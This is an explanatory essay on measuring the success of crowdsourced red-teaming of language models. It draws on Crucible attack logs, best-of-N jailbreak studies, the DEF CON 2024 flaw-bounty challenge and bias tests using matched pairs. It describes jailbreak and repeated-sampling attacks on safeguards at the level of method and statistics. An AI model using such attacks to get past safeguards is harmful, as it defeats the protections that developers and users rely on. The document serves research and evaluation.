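Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed logs from Crucible, a free platform where anyone can try to defeat the protections around a language model. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, where an attempt is a single query. The same logs give four very different success rates (the counts of users per challenge are sums of the paper's figures):

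| What counts as one | Total | With at least one success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attempt | 214,271 | 4,214 | 1.97% |
| A user working on a particular challenge | 6,627 | 3,233 | 48.79% |
| A user | 1,674 | about 986 | 58.9% |
| A challenge | 30 | 30 | 100% |

The first figure would help a company decide how many queries to allow before suspending an account. The second is closer to what a persistent user can achieve. The third means that 41.1% of users never solved a challenge, but it depends on how many challenges each user tried, and half tried no more than two. The last shows only that no challenge went unsolved.

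Users, attacks and user-challenge pairs are easy to mix up. The paper gives 5.2% as the share of users who automated their attempts in one place and as the share of attacks that were automated in another. It also reports that 347 user-challenge pairs involved automation, which is 5.2% of the 6,627 pairs, so the figure is probably the share of pairs.

The 1.97% also depends heavily on a few users and challenges. One user made 37,698 attempts, or 18% of the total, while the median user made 18. The hardest challenge drew 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03% succeeded. Leaving out that challenge raises the overall rate to about 2.6%, although nothing about the models or the other 29 challenges has changed.

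Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation works better than manual work, because pairs that used it ended in a solution 69.5% of the time, against 47.6% for those that didn't. Software also makes more attempts, so persistence may explain part of the gap. The paper's average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't be right, since 868 automated sessions would then contain more attempts than the whole dataset. Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts, and subtracting those from the dataset's total leaves about 72 per automated session. The researchers also labelled every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the label partly measures persistence.

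### The chance of at least one success

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

At Crucible's success rate of 1.97% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 34 attempts is 1 − 0.9803³⁴, or 49%. So a rate that looks negligible can mean that about half of the users who make 34 attempts succeed.

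Crucible users made about 32 attempts per challenge on average, for which the formula gives 47%, close to the actual 48.79%. This agreement is a coincidence, because the chance of success varied widely between challenges. On the easiest challenge, 28% of attempts succeeded. On the hardest, 311 users made about 177 attempts each. If each attempt had a 1.97% chance of success, about 97% of those users would have solved it, but only 14 of the 311 did.

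The formula holds for one task with one fixed p. Using an average p for tasks of unequal difficulty overstates the expected share of tasks solved. Suppose half the tasks are impossible and the other half have a 3.94% chance per attempt, so the average is 1.97%. After 34 attempts, the expected share solved is 37%, not the 49% the formula gives, and more attempts can never raise it above 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in automated attacks using 159 harmful prompts. Each prompt followed the formula, but the average success rate across prompts rose much more slowly because some prompts had tiny chances of success.

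A weak attack method can look strong when the best of its many attempts is compared with another method's single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study by Huang and colleagues that reported 89% success for its own attack method and 31% for an established one. The new method generated 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The established method had one final reply per request. If each reply to a request had a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. If all requests were equally difficult and the selection were perfect, a chance of about 0.6% per reply would produce the 89%. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

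Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the new method on two versions of Llama 2. The average success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings made the outputs more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others, which hardly changes the average but greatly increases how many requests succeed at least once in 49 replies. In another test, they sent each harmful request 50 times with no attack, at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model. The judges were not identical, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but much of the attack's apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

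Repetition also matters for safety because real users can ask again. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack. None succeeded with one reply each, but with 100 replies each, half succeeded according to the stricter of two judges and all succeeded according to the other, which only checked for refusal phrases. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic, so the second judge's figure is weak evidence of harm.

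Changing the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues found one method 32 percentage points ahead of another on the model Vicuna. When they limited each method to five replies per request, the first method fell 50 points behind. They had also reduced how many separate searches the first method ran, so the limit on replies may not explain the whole reversal.

An analyst who knows how the chance of success varies between requests can predict the success rate for a larger number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that have resisted N attempts then shrinks in proportion to N^−a, where a is small if many requests almost never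 succeed. Suppose 40% of requests have resisted 100 attempts and a is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, that share would be divided by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, leaving 16%, so the predicted success rate is 84%.

Using 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted rates after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction. A simpler method was off by about 12 points. The attacks were automated and the attempts were independent, whereas people learn from failures, change their approach and get tired, so extrapolating from a human contest is much riskier.

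### When participants stop

Many participants stop as soon as they succeed, which can distort an average of individual success rates. Suppose everyone has a 10% chance per attempt and stops after the first success. Dividing all the successes by all the attempts gives about 10%, the correct rate. Calculating each person's rate and averaging those rates with equal weight gives about 26%, because everyone who succeeds on the first attempt has a rate of 100%.

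Crucible users sometimes kept attempting a challenge after solving it. They had 4,214 successful attempts but only 3,233 solutions, so 981 successes (23%) came from people who had already solved the challenge. An analyst who wants to know how hard a challenge is to solve for the first time should exclude each user's attempts after their first success.

Participants who give up also make the success rate harder to estimate. Suppose 100 people try a task. Ten succeed on the first attempt, 30 give up, and six of the remaining 60 succeed on the second. Sixteen percent succeeded, but 30 people never made a second attempt. Medical researchers handle patients who leave a trial by calculating the success rate at each stage among those still taking part. In this example that rate is 10% on both attempts, so the estimated chance of success within two attempts is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

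That estimate assumes the people who left would have done as well as those who stayed, but they may not have. Crucible users spent a median of 42 minutes on challenges they never solved and 22 minutes on those they solved, so many who gave up were probably stuck.

Organisers can also bias results by choosing when to end the exercise. If they check the totals every day and stop once one model looks significantly worse, they will find false differences far more often than the usual 5% of the time. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends collecting data until the uncertainty interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This is safer because the rule doesn't depend on which model is ahead.

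### Why conversations by one person are not independent

The usual margin of error assumes that conversations are independent. But one person's conversations reflect the same skill, favourite topics and habits, and often use the same template. If a participant's first five conversations all succeed, the sixth is more likely to succeed than one from another participant, so it adds less information.

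The design effect measures the loss. Suppose each person has m conversations, each outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes from the same person have correlation r. The variance of one person's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²

If the conversations were independent, it would be only mσ². Dividing the first by the second gives

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

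The effective sample size is the number of conversations divided by the design effect. It equals the number of conversations when r is 0 and the number of people when r is 1.

The 2023 DEF CON event produced 17,469 conversations by 2,244 people, about 7.8 per person. If r, the correlation between results from the same person, were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 6.8 × 0.2, or about 2.4, and the effective sample size would be about 7,400. For a failure rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error would grow from 0.44 to 0.68 percentage points.

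This calculation assumes that all participants were equally active. When activity varies, m has to be the average group size over conversations rather than over people, which is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of conversations. If 112 people, or 5% of participants, had produced half of the 17,469 conversations, m would be about 41, the design effect about 9, and the effective sample size about 1,900.

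Real collections can be even more concentrated. In the Anthropic collection, where about 50 workers made most of the attacks, an r of 0.2 would give an effective sample size of about 380. In Crucible, even an r of 0.01 would limit the effective sample to about 3,200 of the 214,271 attempts because of the most active user alone. An analyst should estimate r from the data because it varies with the tasks and the type of failure.

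The formula also shows why recruiting new people helps more than collecting extra conversations from the same people. With 2,244 people, the effective sample size can't exceed 2,244/r, or about 11,200 when r is 0.2, however many conversations they have.

### Calculating an interval

Clustered standard errors are the quickest correction. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the method for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The analyst measures how far each outcome lies from the overall average, then multiplies the deviations for every pair of outcomes in the same group. If outcomes in a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and increase the standard error. The analyst doesn't need to estimate r separately or assume groups are the same size. On three widely used tests, Miller found clustered standard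 errors 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times as large as the usual ones. A ratio of 3.05 means the usual calculation overstated the effective sample size about ninefold.

The choice of group depends on how the data were produced. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, which in a crowdsourced exercise is usually the participant, or the team if people worked in teams. Conversations can also resemble one another because they share a task or a copied text. In their study of Tensor Trust, Chen and colleagues therefore clustered in two ways, by the player under attack and by the text of the attack.

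Whether to treat tasks as groups depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. For Crucible, the uncertainty estimate needs to account for the choice of challenges only if the claim extends beyond these 30 to challenges of this kind, for which 30 is a small sample.

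Resampling whole participants, known as the cluster bootstrap, is slower but works for almost any statistic. For the DEF CON data, a program would draw 2,244 participants at random with replacement, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. It would keep every conversation from the people drawn, recalculate the failure rate, and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these rates forms the interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples each person's texts as well and gives more conservative intervals. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI agents, which resamples the scenarios and then the runs within each one.

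Both clustered standard errors and the bootstrap need a reasonable number of participants, with no one dominating the data. Crucible's most active user supplied 18% of the attempts but would be missing from about 37% of resamples, so the results would vary widely depending on whether a resample included that user. If no conversation in the collection failed, every resample would give a failure rate of zero and the interval would have no width. The paper on classifier performance suggests adding an imaginary participant to the data to prevent this overconfidence.

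Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual formula understates uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. With two failures in 50 conversations, the usual formula gives an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%. Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples, gives 1.1% to 13.5%. Neither formula accounts for clustering. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports on a session in which 20 participants made 82 attempts. The researchers judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if analysts count the ambiguous attempts as unsuccessful and 76% if they exclude them. Analysts should state which rate the interval describes.

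Multilevel models estimate the influence of the participant, the task and the AI model together. A typical version is

log-odds of failure = overall level + participant effect + task effect + model effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and modelling them keeps the predicted probability p between 0 and 1. The analyst assumes that the participant effects follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. This produces partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the average, more strongly when there is less data. Suppose the average success rate is 10%, and the variation between people gives that average the same weight as ten of a person's own attempts. Someone who succeeds in their only attempt gets an estimate of (1 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 18%, while someone who succeeds in all of 100 attempts gets 92%.

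In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting such models. They object that methods like Miller's need roughly 20 to 30 data points per group, which expensive tests of AI agents often can't provide. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives 78%, which they call an overestimate, while their model puts overall performance midway between the two domains, at about 65%. However, 78% is correct for this set of questions. The model's 65% estimates a different quantity, performance on a test that gives the two domains equal weight.

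A newer comparison, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that the cluster bootstrap's estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. On a test of AI agents, a multilevel model's estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The paper's models are part of the HiBayES package, so an independent test would be useful. NIST also found that multilevel models gave narrower intervals on question-and-answer tests, but they required more assumptions.

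Feffer and colleagues fitted such a model to 20,812 of their simulated attacks. A difference of one standard deviation between target models multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and a difference of one standard deviation between types of harm multiplied them by 1.24. Both estimates are rough because there were only five target models and three types of harm. The model had no participant effect because one program made all the attacks. A model for crowdsourced data needs a participant effect because the intervals would usually be too narrow without it.

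Multilevel models can mislead in red-teaming studies in two ways. Their standard form assumes that participant effects are unrelated to the choice of task, but skilled people may seek out the hardest challenges. The model's estimate of the overall level also describes a typical participant's success rate, not the average across participants. If a typical participant succeeds 2% of the time and the participant effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, the average rate is nearly 5%, because a few very successful people raise it.

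Clustered standard errors or the cluster bootstrap are usually adequate for a large event with no dominant participants. A multilevel model is more useful when many participants or tasks have only a few conversations. The intervals from these methods don't account for selection bias. Reports should give the number of participants next to the number of conversations, much as Miller suggests giving the number of groups next to the number of questions.

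### Many comparisons at once

An event with several models and dozens of tasks allows many comparisons, and some differences will look significant by chance. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had 13 models, which form 78 pairs. If all the models were equally vulnerable, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce about four false differences on average. The formula for repeated attempts also applies. If two identical models were compared on each of the contest's 41 scenarios, and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or 88%.

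Holm's method keeps the chance of making any false claim at or below 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Each p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. With 78 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/78, the next below 0.05/77, and so on. Once a p-value misses its limit, that comparison and all those with larger p-values count as inconclusive. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) applied this method to 930 comparisons and kept 452. The researchers had first excluded 828 others with too little data to show a difference, which made the limits for the rest less strict. Analysts should fix an exclusion rule like this before looking at the results.

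Luettgau and colleagues argue that a multilevel model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. Partial pooling does help. Suppose 20 tasks all have a true failure rate of 10% and each has 50 independent conversations. The worst task will typically show a rate of about 18%, and a multilevel model would pull that estimate back towards 10%. But this protection depends on the model's assumptions, and it doesn't correct for an analyst trying several definitions of failure and reporting the most striking result.

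They also propose treating two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But this can happen just because one interval is very wide. If the interval for model A's failure rate is 9% to 11% and model B's is 2% to 30%, the models would count as equivalent, although B's failure rate could be three times A's. A better test is to decide how large a difference would matter, then check whether the interval for the difference between the models excludes differences of that size or larger.

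## Testing whether a failure is systematic

A systematic flaw is a failure that recurs across a defined class of requests at a rate that contradicts what the developer documents or intends. Someone who has found one bad output still has to show how often similar requests fail and what the developer led people to expect. Participants in the second DEF CON challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2024, were asked to show both.

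### The second DEF CON challenge

The organiser, AI Village, runs AI events at the conference and had built the 2023 challenge around single examples of bad behaviour. When it announced the 2024 event, it argued that developers can use such examples to decide where to look but not to measure performance, since any one of them could be a fluke. Participants would instead report flaws. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope the developer has set for a model.

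The target was OLMo, an open language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to catch harmful requests and replies. The developer's claims were in a model card, a document describing what a model is for and how well it performs. One was that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. The organisers deliberately left out many details, and *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the claims as intentionally unachievable. The gaps that participants found therefore reveal little about the accuracy of ordinary model cards.

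Over two days, 495 participants filed 200 reports. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged them on three criteria, which AI Village's *Rubric* sets out:

- significance: whether the behaviour violates the model card;
- consistency: whether a published evaluation already covers the behaviour and, if so, whether the report agrees with it;
- evidence: whether the participant put together the prompts soundly, and whether the results support the claim.

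McGregor and colleagues use "consistency" differently, to mean whether the behaviour violates the documentation. Under the rubric, the ideal report showed a violation that no published evaluation had covered. A report that contradicted an existing evaluation had to meet a higher standard of proof, which is reasonable because there was already evidence against it.

The panel did quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. It sent most reports back at the first check because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common problem was that the participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that such an example proves little because, even if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, finding a failure takes only about 100 tries on average.

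### The $50 and $500 bounties

After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the bounty from $50 to $500 for reports that justified changing the model card. They also added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that produced a violation, to give newcomers a goal while they learned to build a statistical argument. The panel reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, most of them for jailbreaks.

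The lower tier kept people involved but also rewarded the kind of report the organisers had been trying to discourage. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that participants could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, but a jailbreak could still earn $500 if it demonstrated a more general failure.

Dustin Farley, who was fairly new to language models, describes in AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review* how the judges guided him towards the larger bounty. They asked him to quote the claim he was disputing and to compare the documented failure rate with the one he observed. When he ran 20 prompts 25 times each, the judges asked for more data. He eventually concluded that a solid case needed at least 100 different prompts. One of his reports led to a new warning in the model card that altering prompts in a certain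 way could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from 90% to between 66% and 72%.

Adding prompts helps more than repeating the same ones. If results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect for 25 repeats is 13, so Farley's first 500 outputs provided about as much information as 38 independent ones.

Farley earned two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work, for a total of $2,350 of the $7,400 the organisers paid. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early $50 payments. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one participant's experience whether the $50 tier did more good than harm.

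### The winning report on invented legal documents

Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single report. He writes in his account of the event that he began with a jailbreak, then talked to an organiser and realised that the real target was the model card. The card had nothing about legal advice, so he set out to show that the model was unsuitable for giving it.

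He first tried to get the model to agree with common misreadings of the law. This worked, but he had to read every reply closely to check whether it was wrong. He then asked for help with laws he had made up, including a Nevada bill on "AI sanitation". No such bill exists, so a judge without legal training can recognise any summary of it as a fabrication. But testing with invented laws doesn't measure how often the model misstates real ones.

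His first report contained eight prompts, with statistics on how often each had succeeded. The judges replied that it was close to earning the larger bounty but needed 20 different prompts. He revised some of the originals, added 12 about other invented documents, and resubmitted. The organisers then updated the model card to warn that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified professional.

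Twenty prompts can be enough when a model fails almost every time. If 20 fresh prompts all fail, the failure rate for that class of requests is above 86% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 86% would produce 20 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. But not all the prompts in the report were fresh, because Shea-Blymyer had kept some that he already knew would work. So the report is strong evidence that the model readily invents legal documents, but it doesn't reliably measure how often.

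The new warning changed only the documentation, not the model. McGregor and colleagues say that participants did not see another document in which the developer had already ruled out legal advice. They argue that the warning makes responsible users much less likely to file case law invented by a chatbot, as some lawyers have done, but they did not test this.

### Why the original transcripts cannot measure the failure rate

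Suppose participants send 1,000 different prompts from one class of requests, once each, and the model fails on 50. Those 50 transcripts have a failure rate of 100%, as does any set of only successful attacks, regardless of the rate for the whole class.

Sending the same 50 prompts again removes failures that were due to luck, but the set can still contain far too many of the hardest prompts. If all 1,000 prompts have a 5% chance of failing, two or three of the 50 will fail the second time, which is about the right rate. But suppose 40 of the 1,000 prompts always fail and the other 960 fail 1% of the time. The first round again produces about 50 failures, and about 40 of those prompts fail again. The retest then gives a failure rate of about 80%, when the rate for the whole class is still 5%.

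The 80% is useful to an engineer who wants prompts that reliably reproduce the fault, but it is not an estimate of how often the model fails on other requests of the same kind. A participant who edits a prompt until it works creates the same bias, because only the successful version ends up in the report.

At DEF CON, the software logged every prompt and output, so participants could not hide attempts in which the model had performed well. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. Logging makes selective reporting easier to detect, but the prompts may still be unrepresentative. Cattell and colleagues propose letting a developer reject a report if its samples were biased and an unbiased set would show no violation. The person who filed the report could appeal to independent adjudicators, who could ask the developer for the data behind the rejection.

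### How to retest a suspected flaw

A retest uses the original transcripts to decide what to test and new prompts to measure it.

1. **Define the class of requests.** In the geography task, Mira got the model to name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The class might be questions about countries whose capital is not their largest city. A class that contains only Australia would merely restate the original failure, and one that contains all geography questions could hide it.
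2. **Write fresh prompts from that class.** Ideally, they come from a list that has nothing to do with the model's behaviour. For a test of copyright infringement, the rubric suggests using the 1,000 most popular songs on a streaming service. Mira's analyst could list all the relevant countries, remove Australia and draw from the rest at random. If no list exists, the prompts should come from someone who doesn't know which earlier ones failed and doesn't try out the new ones first.
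3. **Repeat each prompt several times.** Each repeat should be a new conversation with the same version and settings of the model. Repeats distinguish prompts that always fail from those that fail occasionally.
4. **Log and label every result.** This includes correct answers, refusals and ambiguous cases. The DEF CON software gave participants no way to label outputs by hand, and McGregor and colleagues consider this the most valuable feature to add.
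5. **Compare the result with the documented rate.** Both rates must use the same unit. If each reply has a 5% chance of failing independently, about 23% of prompts will fail at least once in five replies, so a prompt that fails once in five can't simply count as a failure.

The analyst should choose the number of prompts in advance and not stop when the result looks convincing. The retest also has to use the system that the documentation describes. While reviewing reports, the DEF CON judges discovered that WildGuard was set up more permissively than they expected. When it detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse but did not block the answer. Many of the reported flaws partly reflected this setup, which participants could not see.

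### A worked example

Suppose an analyst tests the claim that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. She writes 100 new such questions and, to keep the calculation simple, uses only the first reply to each. The model answers 12 of them instead of refusing.

If the documentation is right, each prompt has at most a 5% chance of failing. At exactly 5%, the probability of 12 or more failures is

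P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 12 to 100

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts fail. The total is about 0.4%, so the result would be very surprising if the documented rate held for these requests. This 0.4% is not the probability that the documentation is right. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval of 7% to 20% for the failure rate, so the analyst can be fairly confident that the rate is above 5% but not that it is close to 12%.

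A test with more prompts can detect smaller differences from the documented rate. With 100 prompts, ten failures are enough to reject that rate at the usual 5% level, and a model with a true failure rate of 12% would fail at least that often about 77% of the time. With 20 prompts, rejection takes four failures, and the same model would produce at least four only about 21% of the time.

Several mistakes could make the result look stronger than it is:

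- **Reused prompts.** If the set contained eight earlier prompts that always fail and 92 fresh ones, a model with the documented failure rate would produce 12 or 13 failures on average.
- **Judging errors.** If the documentation were right, the automated judge in the earlier labelling example would still flag 12 or more of the 100 replies about 21% of the time. For a test this small, people should read every reply.
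- **Uncertainty in the documented rate.** If the developer's 95% came from a test in which 10 of 200 prompts failed, chance could affect both figures. Fisher's exact test, which compares two such counts, gives a probability of about 3% instead of 0.4%.
- **Choosing the worst of many classes.** If the analyst had tested 20 classes and this one had the lowest p-value, Holm's method would require a value below 0.25%, and the result would miss that limit.

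A sound result disproves a developer's claim only if it tests what the developer claimed. For example, a model could refuse 95% of toxic questions about minority groups overall but only 88% of those about one group. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a 90% refusal rate for toxic questions about left-handed people would justify changing the model card. If the developer promised 95% only as an average, a lower rate for one group does not disprove the claim, although it may be a good reason to document that group's rate separately.

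### When the developer documents no intended behaviour

McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, point out that developers often publish test scores without explaining the model's intended use. An outside analyst can still estimate a failure rate and its interval, but has no stated intention to compare a failure with and has to find a standard elsewhere.

The developer's usage policies, terms of service and marketing may supply one. Cattell and colleagues also propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a use within the scope of flaw reports once it passes a set threshold, such as a certain share of users, even if the developer had never mentioned it. This would stop a developer from avoiding reports by staying silent about a popular use. But outsiders would need the developer's usage data to know whether a use had reached the threshold.

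If neither approach provides a standard, the analyst can choose one, such as a maximum acceptable failure rate, and explain the choice before running the test. The result can show that the model fails too often by that standard, but not that the model's behavior contradicts the developer's intentions.

McGregor and colleagues contrast two ways of writing documentation. A developer can rule out uses as they prove unsafe, as the DEF CON organisers did with legal advice, or list the permitted uses and treat everything else as unsupported. The second approach gives analysts clearer claims to test, but few developers use it for general-purpose models. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a mixture of the two is probably best.

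### Who can judge specialist claims

Some labels in a retest need expert knowledge. At DEF CON, the panel could consult legal experts and used reference tools to check, for example, whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. On the second day, the organisers required submissions in English because the judges had struggled to grade Japanese and Korean. The event therefore could no longer establish systematic flaws in other languages, where the model may have been weaker.

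McGregor and colleagues think the panel may have coped partly because the participants had such similar backgrounds. They recommend that developers who can't judge reports about a particular use consider prohibiting it and training the model to refuse such requests. This would make the developer's responsibilities clearer, but could take away a service that many people find useful. Shea-Blymyer notes that showing a model won't give legal advice probably also requires lawyers, who know best where its safeguards are likely to be inadequate.

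The developer is often the first to judge a flaw report. Even an expert developer has a conflict of interest, because accepting the report may mean admitting a mistake or paying a bounty. The independent panel Cattell and colleagues propose would help, especially when the evidence against a report is confidential. For specialist claims, the panel would need members with relevant expertise, who should settle their criteria before anyone sees the results.

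### Flaw reporting since the event

Most newer proposals focus on getting reports to the right people. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends standard templates, rules for testers and legal protection for those who act in good faith. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. They built a form that can produce one report for several developers, since some flaws affect more than one model. When *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the form's release in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

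Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows the violation of an explicit or implicit policy, so people can report one even if the developer has documented nothing relevant. The report form has only six required fields, and statistical evidence is optional. This makes sense for collecting reports, because the security researchers they consulted warned that long forms would put people off. But a single bad output is enough for a report, so the recipient still has to find out whether the failure is systematic.

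Some bounty programmes set a numerical threshold, but it may not measure whether a failure is systematic. OpenAI requires an agent hijacking to work at least half the time, which tests how reliably an attack can be repeated. One prompt that works 60% of the time would pass, even if no similar prompt ever worked. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects to such a threshold for a different reason, arguing that a vulnerability can cause substantial damage even if it can be reproduced in only one scenario.

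## Testing for harms that appear only in comparisons between groups

A retest can show that a model often writes demeaning replies about women, but testing whether it treats women worse than men also requires replies about men. Red-teaming transcripts rarely contain that comparison, no matter how many biased outputs the participants collect.

Suppose a collection has 300 conversations in which a model insulted migrants and 30 in which it insulted native-born people. If participants held 3,000 conversations about migrants and 300 about native-born people, the model failed in 10% of the conversations about each group, and the tenfold gap comes from what participants chose to ask about. Even if the rates differed, the reason might be that participants wrote harsher prompts about migrants. Assigning target groups at random, as STAR did, evens out the number of conversations about each group,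 but people may still write different prompts for different groups. For each request about a migrant, the analyst needs the model's reply to the same request about a native-born person, which is usually missing from the collection.

### Building matched pairs

In a matched-pair test, the analyst generates the missing replies. She writes new prompts to test a pattern she suspects from the transcripts, as in any retest, but each prompt has two versions that differ only in the group. She then compares how often each version produces the harm.

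Suppose participants flagged reference letters in which a model praised women's warmth and ignored their professional ability. The analyst first writes a criterion that could apply to anyone, such as counting a letter as harmful if it leaves out the ability described in the prompt. A criterion such as "demeaning to women" would guarantee a difference between groups, because no letter about a man could meet it. She then writes prompts for a range of jobs, each in two versions that differ only in the name and pronouns.

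Since replies to identical prompts also vary, the analyst needs many pairs, several replies to each version, or both.

The judge should not know which group a reply was for. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge pairs of replies for harmful stereotypes. When they told the judge which group had received which reply, it labelled nearly any difference as harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. The judge in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) compares a reply with one to the same conversation without the user's identity markers, and rates only how much the substance differs. Its instructions forbid it to consider what caused the difference, because the design of the experiment and the number of comparisons are supposed to establish that.

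### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose the analyst sends 500 pairs, with one reply to each version, and gets these results:

| | Harm for group B | No harm for group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm for group A | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| No harm for group A | 20 | 410 | 430 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The rate of harm is 14% for group A and 10% for group B, a difference of 4 percentage points. The 440 pairs with the same result for both groups add nothing to this difference. Only group A was harmed in 40 pairs and only group B in 20, so the difference is (40 − 20) / 500.

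McNemar's test therefore uses only the 60 pairs that disagree. If the model treated the groups alike, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Calling the two counts b and c, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.67

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 7 points, so its size is uncertain.

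An analyst who ignored the pairing and compared 70 out of 500 with 50 out of 500 would get a p-value of about 0.05. Some requests produce bad letters for everyone, and pairing removes that variation.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 500 pairs came from 50 templates, each used with ten pairs of names, and differences within a template had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 2.8. Dividing the test statistic by 2.8 raises p to about 0.12. If each version has several replies, the analyst can instead average the differences in failure rates across prompts. The uncertainty of that average depends on how much the differences vary from prompt to prompt.

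Small differences require far more pairs. If a share q of the pairs disagree, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% level is approximately

n ≈ 7.85 × q / d²

In the example, q, the share of pairs that disagree, is 12%. Detecting a four-point difference then takes about 590 pairs, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 9,400 pairs (18,800 replies). If only 2% of pairs disagreed, about 1,600 pairs would be enough to detect a one-point difference. Clear criteria and a consistent judge reduce the number of pairs needed because fewer pairs disagree by accident.

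### The Singapore challenge of 2024

The best-known crowdsourced exercise on cultural bias took place in November 2024, when Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 people from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Five people from each country tested the models and one judged the results, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report*.

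IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a challenge in which experts from each participating country, mostly in language and culture, first listed the stereotypes that worried them. Each team then tested three of four models, whose names were disguised, in one session in English and another in Mandarin, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Korean, Thai or Vietnamese. Participants flagged replies they considered biased and explained why. Judges then marked each reply as harmful or not, though a few remained disputed.

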